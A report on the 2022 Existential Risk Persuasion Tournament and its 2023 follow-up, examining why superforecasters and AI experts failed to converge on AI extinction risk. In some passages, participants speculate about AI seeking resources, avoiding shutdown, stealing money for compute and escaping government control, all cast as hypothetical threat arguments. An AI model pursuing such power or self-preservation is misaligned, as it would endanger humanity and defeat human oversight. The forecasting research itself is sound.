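# The low-effort critique of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

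## The 2022 tournament and its disagreement about AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition about threats to humanity's survival. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate and useful, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within about two years. The rest were experts, most of them on a particular danger such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. FRI offered participants money for good forecasts and for explanations that persuaded others. Months of argument did little to bring the two groups closer together. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

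If informed people argue seriously for months and still differ eightfold, their disagreement is presumably deep. But Peter McCluskey, who took part, and several others have said that participants engaged too little with opposing arguments for the result to mean much. This report calls these complaints "the low-effort critique", though McCluskey didn't use that phrase. Whether the critique succeeds depends partly on who signed up, what FRI paid them for, and how much of the work they did.

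### Who took part

The project began in the summer of 2021, when Philip Tetlock and Ezra Karger applied for a grant. Tetlock's earlier forecasting contests had identified the superforecasters, and Karger, an economist, is now FRI's research director. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his own estimates of the risks to humanity, and many people were citing those numbers. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger recalled that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what a large group thought about such risks.

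The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, used the event's original name and said that superforecasters would be teamed with subject-matter experts. FRI also wrote to existential-risk organisations, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, with a third to settle disputes, and FRI chose 80 experts: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate, and 15 generalists studying long-run risks to humanity. In FRI's results, a "domain expert" is someone forecasting on their own subject, so there are about 30 domain experts on AI. They ranged from well-published researchers to people early in their careers.

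The other 89 participants were superforecasters. Bridget Williams gives these group sizes in a post written with FRI. Rose Hadshar reverses them in a similar post on the AI forecasts, but that must be a mistake, because the same post counts answers from 88 superforecasters.

Among the experts, 44% reported spending more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the July 2023 post that introduced the results, noted that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in the effective altruism movement. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample and doesn't claim that they represent their fields.

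Self-selection may have affected both the superforecasters and the experts. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not join because they thought the experts were simply wrong about these risks and did not expect to enjoy the exercise. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed out because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks.

### The questions and the four stages

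Every participant had to forecast the main existential risks. For AI, FRI asked about the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. FRI spent about six months on the definitions because earlier surveys had used "AI risk" for outcomes ranging from annoyance to human extinction. Participants also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as the cost of the largest AI training run, and could answer more if they liked.

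In the first stage, participants forecast alone. They then joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts from all the fields, and revised their forecasts after discussion. The third stage merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts argued in the same group. In the last stage, each team read other teams' forecasts, and its members could update their own again. FRI asked for written reasons as well as numbers throughout.

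The tournament lasted months, but superforecasters and experts shared a team only from the third stage on, which matters for judging their debate. They communicated only in writing, on an online platform. FRI set no minimum hours, arranged no calls and had nobody step in when two people were talking past each other.

The teams summarised their arguments in joint rationales, from which Hadshar compiled the main points on AI. Those who thought extinction unlikely argued that killing everyone would be difficult in practice, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little from the effort of reaching them. They also expected regulators to keep AI away from critical systems. Those who thought extinction more likely listed possible means, such as engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons, and argued that an AI able to improve itself might find others. Some added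 that a hostile system might need to succeed only once. Participants also disagreed about whether the recent pace of AI progress would last and whether developers could give AI systems the goals they intended.

### What FRI paid for

FRI rewarded ordinary accuracy on questions resolving by 2030. It set aside part of its grant for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and tied them to a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Squared error is a common example. Someone who believes an event has probability p but reports q expects a penalty of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p, so reporting any other probability costs money on average.

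Because a bonus payable in 2100 motivates nobody, FRI used reciprocal scoring for the longer-run questions. This method judges a forecast by how closely it matches the median forecast of other forecasters. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method and tested it on questions that would soon be resolved. About 1,500 members of the public were divided into three groups. One group earned money for accuracy, another earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say, and a control group had no such incentive. People who predicted the superforecasters were as accurate as people paid for accuracy, and both groups beat the control. This is decent evidence that the method works for short-run questions, but nobody yet knows whether it works for forecasts about the end of the century.

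In the XPT, participants gave their own forecast for each long-run question and then predicted two medians, one for the superforecasters and one for the experts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the superforecasters' median for some disaster is 1% and the experts' is 5%. Ana's own forecast is 10%, but she guesses 2% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts. Ben's own forecast is 1%, and he guesses 1% for the superforecasters and 12% for the experts. If the penalty is the sum of the squared errors in percentage points (a simplification), Ana's total is 1 + 1 = 2 and Ben's is 0 + 49 = 49. Ana does much better, and her own 10% forecast has no effect on her score.

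Karger says explicitly that the personal long-run forecasts, which supply FRI's headline figures, earned forecasters nothing. Hadshar's description of the forecasts for years after 2030 as incentivised is true only of the guesses about other people's forecasts. FRI also paid cash prizes for persuasion, which went to the people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. A forecaster could thus earn money by understanding the other camp or by writing something that colleagues valued, and could keep an extreme personal forecast for 2100 without losing money. The scheme gave people much more reason to learn what their opponents believed than to work out whether those opponents were right.

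The reciprocal scores give some indication of how well the two groups understood each other. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they knew from years of shared discussion. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. In both groups, people with higher scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts in the top fifth had a median of 0.24% for AI extinction by 2100, which was lower than the superforecasters' overall figure, though five people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

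### The forecasts for 2100

The medians below come from Hadshar, from the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement and the discussion under it, and from Karger's interview with Rodriguez and Harris. In the rows for a single cause, the experts are specialists in that subject. The rows for all causes cover every expert in the tournament.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
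| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.0043% | 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

In percentage points, the groups disagreed more about AI than about any other single risk. They agreed almost exactly on natural hazards, for which the historical record supplies a base rate (a frequency to start from). There is no such base rate for AI. Karger takes the groups' agreement where a base rate exists as a sign that the experts were not just inflating every small probability.

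The size of the disagreement about AI depends on the date and on how one measures it. The experts' median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%, a ratio of 200. For extinction by 2050, the medians were 1.1% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 37, and for extinction by 2100 the ratio was about eight. The difference in percentage points grew with later dates. Someone multiplying these probabilities by the harm from extinction will care about the ratio, while the difference in percentage points matters more to a government that wants to keep a risk below some fixed level.

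The superforecasters also expected AI to keep advancing. Their median date for an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. The groups disagreed much more about how such systems would affect the world. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that annual global economic growth would exceed 15% at some point before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

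### How little the groups moved

Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris the median forecasts of AI extinction risk from the start and end of the tournament. In the first stage, before any discussion, the median was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. The final medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, and the ratio fell from 12 to about 8.

The gap halved only because the experts lowered their estimate. The superforecasters lowered theirs slightly too, which on its own would have widened the gap. Persuasion may explain the experts' change, but so may the news during those months, which Karger says could have reassured them that AI safety was getting more attention. A standard test finds the narrowing significant at the usual 5% level, but it treats the forecasts as independent, which they hardly were after participants had spent weeks reading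 each other's comments. Karger puts little weight on the result and describes persuasion overall as "largely a wash". FRI could not measure convergence on the shorter-run questions because too few people had given both an early and a late forecast.

Dropout also makes the comparison harder to interpret. According to a reader's comment under the announcement, which draws on the full report, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts left before the end. Karger accepts that losing so many more experts made it much harder to measure changes of mind, and that FRI may have underestimated how much a complete group would have updated. Karger also thinks that those who left would mostly not have moved much anyway, though that is hard to check. The final medians seem to include many of the people who left. If 19% of 89 superforecasters left, about 72 remained, yet 88 contributed to the AI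 extinction median. Some of the "final" forecasts must then be the last numbers of people who never finished the debate, which would make it look as if the groups changed their minds less than the people who stayed did.

Participants wrote more than five million words in all, by Karger's recollection, or roughly 30,000 for each person who started. About a million concerned AI. Those are large totals for a study of this kind, but they don't show how evenly people shared the writing or how much anyone read. The low-effort critique depends on how many hours people spent, and the record is thinnest there. FRI's headline accounts of participation give no hours per person. Karger mentioned in passing an exercise that would take experts 50 hours, but he was describing the size of the commitment, not reporting logged time. Fifty hours would be about three hours a week for four months, and it had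 to cover several fields of risk, dozens of possible questions and everyone else's comments, so the share left for AI extinction would have been small.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few minds changed even among the most active participants. This counts against the low-effort critique, because if low effort fully explained the lack of persuasion, these participants should have changed their minds. But they were only the most active relative to others in the tournament, and if most people did little, even they may not have debated thoroughly.

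FRI's full report presents the outcome as a scientific puzzle. The researchers had expected rational forecasters with a financial incentive to persuade each other to move closer together as they exchanged evidence, and they asked why the forecasters had not done so after months of debate and millions of words.

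## What participants and readers said was wrong with the debate

In July 2023, the month FRI released its results, McCluskey published an account of taking part, and one reader replied that the account made the forecasters' failure to converge "essentially non-puzzling". If the forecasters had hardly examined each other's reasons, nobody should expect them to have changed their minds.

### McCluskey's account

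McCluskey took part as a superforecaster but disagreed with many of the others about AI. His main complaint was that the debate covered too much. The tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have dropped most of them during the persuasion stages and argued about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability in every area. He wanted to discuss when such a system would become dangerous if its goals were wrong, and how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. The nearest questions on FRI's list were poor substitutes. One asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare that AGI existed. Others asked about very fast economic growth, which McCluskey thought something short of AGI could produce.

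Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was more hype. McCluskey understood why, since someone who follows the field through headlines sees 75 years of exaggeration, with real AI always about 30 years away. He believed that people had recently gone from overrating AI to underrating it, but he couldn't get the doubters to look closely enough to understand his reasons. His main success was with a participant who was mystified by how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed them to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, and they came to think the problem might be solvable. He guessed that this person had similar objections that never came up.

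McCluskey admits he was badly prepared. He had spent so long among people who took AI seriously that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people thought otherwise. He wanted to show how much of human thinking the most general AI systems could already replace. He had the impression that this share had risen from under 1% to around 10% in a decade, but he never managed to support it with solid evidence. The impression alone gave superforecasters little reason to change their forecasts, so some of the fault lay with McCluskey's case.

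McCluskey was unimpressed by the experts too. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. He wrote that perhaps most changes of mind during the tournament were "the blind leading the blind". But he dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants. FRI's experts included well-published AI researchers, and one of the superforecasters has since mentioned having a doctorate in machine learning. Many experts left early, so a team could easily have ended up with no active specialist, and his criticism may be right about his own team but not about the tournament as a whole.

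He also thought that rewarding people for matching the median encouraged groupthink and discouraged them from relying on evidence that was hard to explain, though the incentives were probably too weak to have much effect. He paid little attention to the prizes for persuasive comments. To find new discussion in the software, he had to work through many separate pages. People also often entered their forecasts in the wrong order, which hid the forecasts from their teammates.

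### Other participants' recollections

Damien Laird, another participant, blamed the format. He had often had conversations in which both people learned something and changed their beliefs, but he wasn't sure this had ever happened in a comment thread, where replies arrive much later. Throughout the tournament he wanted to set up a chat server and arrange calls. He conceded that calls would be hard to organise and would make it harder for researchers to analyse what people said to each other.

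Laird wrote a post-mortem about falling engagement in his team in March 2023, four months before FRI published its results, so he can't have been explaining away a finding he disliked. A teammate agreed with his description and added that some answers were plainly careless. People gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because the longer period includes the shorter one. Someone forecast that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. Another participant, apparently from a different team, saw equally strange answers and suspected that FRI had not been very strict in selecting superforecasters. A few absurd numbers hardly affect the median of 88 forecasts, but they suggest that some people weren't trying.

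Others described teams in which most members kept quiet. One participant, who was surprised that FRI had apparently classed them as a superforecaster, estimated that a third of the group joined the discussion. Another put it at about a fifth after the first round, with only two or three people answering many of the questions. Someone else worked hard on the first set of forecasts, lost interest when nobody on the team, including them, started a discussion, and asked to withdraw. A software engineer who believed FRI had counted them as an expert spent hours on research early on, then procrastinated. The engineer changed a few forecasts after team debate, but thought a weekend in a conference room would have worked far better.

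In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, a participant wrote that, according to their notes, a single forecast about pandemics had taken about 90 minutes. At that rate, first forecasts on 15 questions, before any debate, would take more than 22 hours, nearly half of the 50 hours that Karger mentioned for experts. The figure is probably high, because this participant took more careful notes than most. Comments from teammates usually took over a week to arrive, and by then the participant had forgotten the details. The team was a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames, and the participant thought groups of three to five would have felt more engaging.

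A biology expert recalled going along with everyone else's forecasts on AI, having little to contribute. Others seem to have borrowed their reasoning. One participant thought that about an eighth of their group had taken a published forecast by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which multiplies a series of conditional probabilities, and put in their own numbers. Copying is a sensible way to get through a long list of questions outside one's field, but someone who copies a forecast can't defend it or say what would change it. The biology expert also failed to convince superforecasters about engineered pathogens, partly because the tournament's rules restricted discussion of dangerous information, which more effort would not have changed.

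Some participants remembered the debate more favourably. One thought that most of the best discussions came in the later stages. Another recalled that several teammates had written detailed, well-supported rationales and that the team had raised many routes to extinction. The team also discussed AI plenty, this person said, but it "just didn't change people's minds". The same participant doubted that many minds had changed on nuclear weapons or natural pathogens either, since everyone had much the same information. An expert remembered persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates of risk by mentioning considerations they had missed and correcting misreadings of the questions, but accepted that this made little difference overall.

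One participant agreed with McCluskey that the debate had been shallow, but blamed the people worried about AI. The participant said most of them understood machine learning only superficially and had not engaged with serious critics such as the AI researcher Quintin Pope. This is the most awkward testimony for McCluskey, because he would expect a deeper debate to raise the superforecasters' estimates, while this participant would presumably expect it to lower the experts'. The low-effort critique by itself implies that a deeper debate would have changed some estimates, but not which group's.

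These accounts come from a small number of people who chose to write, many after seeing the results, and each saw only part of the tournament. People who found the exercise frustrating had more reason to comment than those who found it adequate. The accounts also overlap. McCluskey had interacted a bit with Laird during the tournament and considered him more competent and diligent than most superforecasters. The complaint about impossible probabilities came from Laird's own group. It's fair to conclude that some teams barely functioned, but the comments don't show how many.

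### Scott Alexander's version

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander brought the argument to a larger audience that July in an essay, also available as the Astral Codex Ten Podcast episode *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). Alexander had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, far above either group's median. The tournament seemed to have removed his usual grounds for disagreeing with a panel because it included both subject experts and proven forecasters.

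Alexander's answer relied on McCluskey's account. He argued that many participants had probably not encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that even some of the AI experts might have worked on something unrelated, such as robot arms. He thought a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little for even a clever newcomer to absorb the subject. He had also heard and rejected the superforecasters' stated reasons many times. He still lowered his own estimate somewhat.

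One reader objected that the arguments are easy to understand. In this reader's view, a child can follow the story of a machine that destroys humanity to make paperclips, and the superforecasters had surely met the idea, at least in films, and just found it implausible. I think this objection is too quick, because someone can know the story without knowing the replies to the obvious objections. But Alexander was guessing at what participants knew, and his guess fits the superforecasters better than the experts, far more of whom had recently worked on existential risk. Unfamiliarity with the arguments might explain why the superforecasters' estimates stayed low, but it does much less to explain why the experts, who had heard the arguments, stayed well above them.

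Judging how far to trust people's forecasts by the quality of their reasons has another problem. Someone who already puts the risk at 33% will find most arguments for 0.38% unconvincing, and will be tempted to conclude that the people making them did not try.

### Five complaints and what each predicts

The critics combine several complaints. They are easier to test separately, because each calls for a different repair and predicts a different result.

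| Complaint | Repair | What should happen if the complaint is right |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time per question | Give the same people many more hours on AI alone | The gap narrows as the hours increase |
| Shallow engagement | Have each side restate the other's case and answer its main points | The gap narrows once people understand the opposing case, even without many extra hours |
| Attrition | Keep nearly everyone active until the end | The full group converges more than in 2022, as the people who stayed active in 2022 should already have done |
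| The wrong people | Recruit machine-learning specialists and people who know the arguments well | Better-informed participants persuade the others, or begin closer together |
| A bad format | Use calls, small groups and a moderator | The gap narrows with the same people and the same hours |

If a study fixed all five problems and the groups converged, it would be unclear which fix had worked. If the groups still disagreed, that would count against all five complaints. FRI's follow-up study made several of the fixes together.

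One participant in the 2022 tournament raised the problem of attrition in a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) results. FRI had required activity on the forum in the first team stage, the participant said, but no longer did by the time the two groups met, months in. The participant thought other causes of the failure to converge were stronger, including team loyalty and each group's existing bias. FRI's finding that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds also suggests that attrition was not the main cause.

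The complaint that the wrong people took part has been partly tested. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups expected too little progress in AI, superforecasters more so. McCluskey was therefore right that his colleagues underrated AI in 2022. The resolved questions can't settle whether they also underrated the chance that AI will kill everyone.

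### Testing the critique on its own evidence

McCluskey's account doesn't support the simplest form of the critique, that participants needed more time. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, and he says discussion reached drastically diminishing returns after a couple of weeks. Towards the end, participants spent a fair amount of time writing team summaries and reading those of other teams. He found almost nothing new in them, and other teams had rarely thought of anything important that his had missed. If time had been the main constraint, good arguments should have kept appearing. His evidence is much more consistent with poorly directed effort. People made the easy points on dozens of questions and never got far into the few that mattered most. But discussion can also stall because participants don't challenge each other, so this doesn't prove that a better discussion would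 have stalled as soon.

McCluskey's largest change of mind took very little debate. He had put the risk of extinction from natural causes by 2100 at 0.01%, but he raised it to 2% after someone pointed out that an alien invasion might count and the organisers confirmed that it would. The few participants who took that possibility seriously hardly agreed on how to model it. A single consideration can evidently move a forecaster a long way in this format if it is new to them and they find it plausible. Many superforecasters had already heard the claim that AI might become very powerful and didn't find it plausible.

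The participant McCluskey had persuaded in the exchange about Pearl later came forward, still a skeptic about AI extinction, and listed twelve things that would have to go wrong for it to happen. They included the development of AGI, large advances in robotics, governments giving up control, and a failure to monitor the system. This person suggested that much of the disagreement could come from giving each step a probability of 70% or of 90%. With twelve steps, 0.7¹² is about 1.4% and 0.9¹² is about 28%. If McCluskey won one argument completely and raised a single step from 70% to 90%, the estimate would rise only from 1.4% to 1.8%. Five such changes would raise it to about 5%.

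The participant called this a very simple way of looking at it, and people worried about AI would deny that all twelve steps are necessary or that they are independent. Still, the arithmetic shows how participants could persuade one another in a debate while the medians barely changed. It somewhat supports McCluskey's wish to concentrate on a few central questions, though a few might not be enough if the doubts really are spread over a dozen steps.

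The debate seems to have worked on one AI question, in which FRI asked what the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost. McCluskey reports that forecasts converged more on this question than on most other AI questions. The domain experts' figure fell from $10 billion to $180 million. By the end, the participants least worried about AI expected $100 million in 2030, and the most worried expected $156 million. If people with the same software and the same crowded list of questions could agree on this, the format can't have made persuasion impossible. But people can look up and extrapolate past computing costs, and there is no similar record for the risk of extinction.

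But the fall may reflect a change in who answered rather than persuasion. Only two domain experts answered a closely related optional question about the amount of computing, compared with 27 who gave a forecast for AI extinction, and FRI could not measure convergence on questions of this kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three experts first forecast $180 million, $10 billion and $12 billion, so their median is $10 billion. If the two with the higher forecasts dropped out, the median would fall to $180 million without anyone changing their mind.

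If the experts did change their minds, their forecasts probably became less accurate. McCluskey's own forecast for 2030 was $12 billion. When he wrote in July 2023, he had already seen an estimate that the next model from the AI company Anthropic would cost up to $150 million. For 2024, the superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $65 million, and Alexander noted that OpenAI's GPT-4 seemed to have cost around $60 million already. McCluskey thought the large drop in the experts' figure probably meant something important, but he couldn't say what. He didn't expect the answer to change many people's minds about catastrophe, because the cost of an experiment had too little to do with what they disagreed about.

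## The follow-up study that gave both sides more time

When McCluskey published his account in July 2023, FRI had already finished a second study that removed many of the faults he described. In it, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked on that subject alone during April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They cite McCluskey, Laird and Alexander, and write that they designed the study partly to assess such criticisms. Only Laird had published before the study began, a month earlier, so FRI can't have designed it in response to the other two.

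FRI had its own reasons to change the format. Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in 80,000 Hours' *#200* that in some XPT exchanges, someone would cite a philosopher's estimate of a risk, a superforecaster would answer that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence, and the two would keep arguing without making progress. The new study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree must state each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds.

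### Who took part and what they did

FRI recruited 11 "skeptics" from among the XPT participants who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts, and all had stood out for good written reasoning and a collaborative manner. For the "concerned" camp, FRI wanted 11 people likely to put the risk above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew AI well. Several had strong public records on short-run forecasts. FRI looked for people who could explain the concerned view clearly, so its selection only partly addresses McCluskey's complaint about missing machine-learning expertise.

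Participants agreed to work three to ten hours a week for eight weeks, and FRI paid them hourly for up to ten hours a week. They each put in between 25 and 100 hours, some of it unpaid. The median was 80 hours among the skeptics and 31 among the concerned. Karger mentioned 50 hours for XPT experts, but that time had to cover several kinds of catastrophe. The typical skeptic in the follow-up therefore spent far more time on AI than almost anyone could have in 2022.

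The skeptics spent some of their extra time preparing. FRI asked them to read the *Most Important Century* essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and other material on AI risk that the foundation's staff recommended. Most of them also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. The concerned camp had no matching course in skeptical arguments. The design was therefore a good test of Alexander's suspicion that superforecasters didn't know the case for AI risk, but a weaker test of the opposite suspicion, that worried experts had spent too long talking to each other.

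Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other camp. They summarised each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls, and a few went ahead without a moderator. The moderated calls took up about 70 hours of participants' time in total, or slightly more than three hours each. Laird had wanted calls in the XPT. The follow-up study included them, but most of the argument still took place in writing.

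On the study's online forum, moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when an exchange turned combative. In one published exchange, a skeptic with the alias Blake asked why an immortal AI that wanted humanity gone would be in any hurry. A moderator answered that the expanding universe puts more resources out of reach every year, and that humans might build a rival system. Blake thought a truly intelligent system was unlikely to be so obsessed with resources, and might want only a few solar panels and some mathematics to do. The moderator replied that nearly any purpose is easier to achieve with more resources, and later asked whether Blake would worry more if a deployed AI stole money to buy computing power. The exchange took about a week, less time than one XPT participant had waited for a single reply. However, a member of FRI's staff was making the case for risk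 here, rather than a concerned participant.

### How far the forecasts moved

All 22 participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The term covered human extinction and also a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below 1 million. It is slightly broader than the XPT's extinction question. Rosenberg and colleagues report these forecasts:

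| Camp | Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | Median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics | Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics | Range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | Median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned | Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned | Range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The skeptics' median forecast rose while their mean fell, so the camp as a whole didn't clearly become more worried. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one more raised a forecast only to correct a typing error. In the concerned camp, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one.

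The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.88 percentage points. It shrank by only 8% in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). That gap was ln(0.25/0.75) − ln(0.001/0.999), or about 5.81, at the start and ln(0.20/0.80) − ln(0.0012/0.9988), or about 5.34, at the end.

The two figures differ because a change near zero is small in percentage points even when it is proportionally large. The skeptics' median rose by a fifth, but that was only 0.02 of a percentage point. Log-odds instead measure proportional changes in the odds. The concerned camp's odds fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4. They started at 333 times the skeptics' odds and ended at 208 times. Log-odds are the better measure of persuasion because, in probability theory, a piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to them whatever a person's starting estimate.

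By both measures, the gap narrowed proportionally more in the XPT, by about half in percentage points and about 18% in log-odds. The comparison is rough, because the XPT lost half its experts, its question was narrower, and the skeptics in the second study had already been through one debate. Still, the longer and better-organised debate seems to have narrowed the gap less, which suggests that lack of time was not the main obstacle.

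Even the small movement in 2023 was partly due to events outside the study. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and regulators and the public were starting to react. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave policy responses as the reason. Their forecasts fell from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20%, and from 21% to 18%. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason.

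The debate may have contributed to the policy updates, though. The participant who ended at 18% said they had thought harder about regulation, which their original model had mostly left out, and skeptics had argued throughout that society would respond to the danger.

The camps also forecast the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. The skeptics thought this was likelier than an existential catastrophe, but the gap between the camps remained large, so the dispute wasn't mainly about whether a few people would survive.

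### Whether each side understood the other

People can spend 80 hours on a debate without taking in their opponents' arguments, so FRI asked everyone in a final survey for the best three arguments on each side. It then compared the arguments each camp gave for its own position with those the other camp gave for that position.

The skeptics argued that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned participants named all three points when they summarised the skeptics' case, and also mentioned that humans might catch and control dangerous systems in time. They said less about the skeptics' doubts that AI systems would want to harm people or that dangerous systems would arrive by 2100.

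Skeptics summarised the concerned case about as well. They named the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals, commercial pressure to be careless, and the weakness of historical base rates for something so new. They also named instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Blake wrote this part in the voice of an exasperated opponent who complained that the smug skeptics had offered no convincing reply.

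The concerned camp's own list of arguments began with the claim that humanity survives only if many things go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, noticed that the skeptics' version of the list left this out. The omission could be serious, because the argument mirrors the skeptics' own leading one. But Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant who gave it in the survey, which makes the omission easier to excuse.

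The test was fairly lenient. FRI's researchers judged the match themselves and didn't ask participants during the project whether the other side had understood them. When they asked what each camp thought of the other, seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned camp and one was dissatisfied, while six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics and three were dissatisfied. Some participants added that their opponents had misunderstood their arguments or got facts wrong.

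Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against the idea that the camps disagreed because of a lack of engagement, good participants or mutual understanding, but in their conclusion they call it "strong". "Moderate" is easier to defend, given how FRI chose the participants and tested their understanding.

### Objections to the study

The selection of the skeptics caused the sharpest dispute on the EA Forum. A superforecaster who had taken part in the XPT but not in the follow-up argued that the result looked bad for the concerned camp. In this person's view, if careful people with no particular reason for bias spend hours on a long, informal argument and still find it weak, its supporters should trust it less. The superforecaster would have felt quite differently if the skeptics had all gone up to 1% or 2%.

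A participant in the follow-up objected that FRI had picked these superforecasters because they gave AI catastrophe a low probability, so failing to convince them was very different from failing to convince superforecasters chosen at random. One of the two domain experts in the skeptic camp replied that the result was still somewhat informative. The skeptics could have raised their low initial estimates by a few points if deeper discussion had exposed flaws in their reasoning, but they didn't.

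The superforecaster conceded having overstated the point, but argued that the less skeptical superforecasters in the XPT probably wouldn't have changed their forecasts even in good conditions. The XPT had tested a fairly ordinary group of superforecasters in poor conditions, the follow-up had tested more skeptical ones in much better conditions, and neither group had changed their forecasts.

That is a reasonable inference, but nobody has tested it directly. The cut-off was not extreme, since the superforecasters' median in the XPT was 0.38% and at least half of them would have met it. The 11 whom FRI chose were more skeptical than that, with a starting median of 0.10% on a slightly broader question. They had also been through months of debate without going above 1%. The rule excluded superforecasters who had put the risk at 2% or 5%, who might have been easier to persuade.

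The sample was also small. With 11 people in each camp, the median is one person's forecast, and five increases against four decreases among the skeptics could easily be chance. FRI kept the groups small so that it could support each participant closely. Eleven people are too few to measure a slight change reliably, but enough to reveal a large one. If unfamiliarity with the arguments had been the main reason the skeptics' estimates were low, several of those estimates should have risen substantially after a median of 80 hours, but none ended above 2%.

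The difference in hours matters more for the concerned camp. Someone who thinks worried experts have never properly faced the skeptical case can point out that they spent a median of only 31 hours on the study, with no assigned reading from the other side. Rosenberg and colleagues say the skeptics spent more time partly because they had extra reading and expert sessions, and partly because they chose to spend longer on their forecasts. The study is therefore better evidence on whether more effort would have raised the skeptics' forecasts than on whether it would have lowered the concerned camp's.

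More time did change some of the concerned camp's answers. FRI asked participants how they would view the risk of existential catastrophe if, by 2030, AI systems had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. After about ten minutes' thought, concerned participants' answers put this among the developments that would alarm them most. After about an hour, the median member said that such events would lower their estimate of the risk to 17%, though individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. This instability is a reason to be cautious about every number in the study, including those that hardly changed.

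Rosenberg and colleagues also concede that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than being able to summarise an argument, and that it may take longer to reach. They suggest trying again with fewer people, more background research and time together in person. The concession is fair, but it makes the low-effort critique harder to test. If 80 hours, an accurate summary and regular calls are not enough engagement, the critique's defenders need to say in advance what would be.

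### How often such exercises change minds

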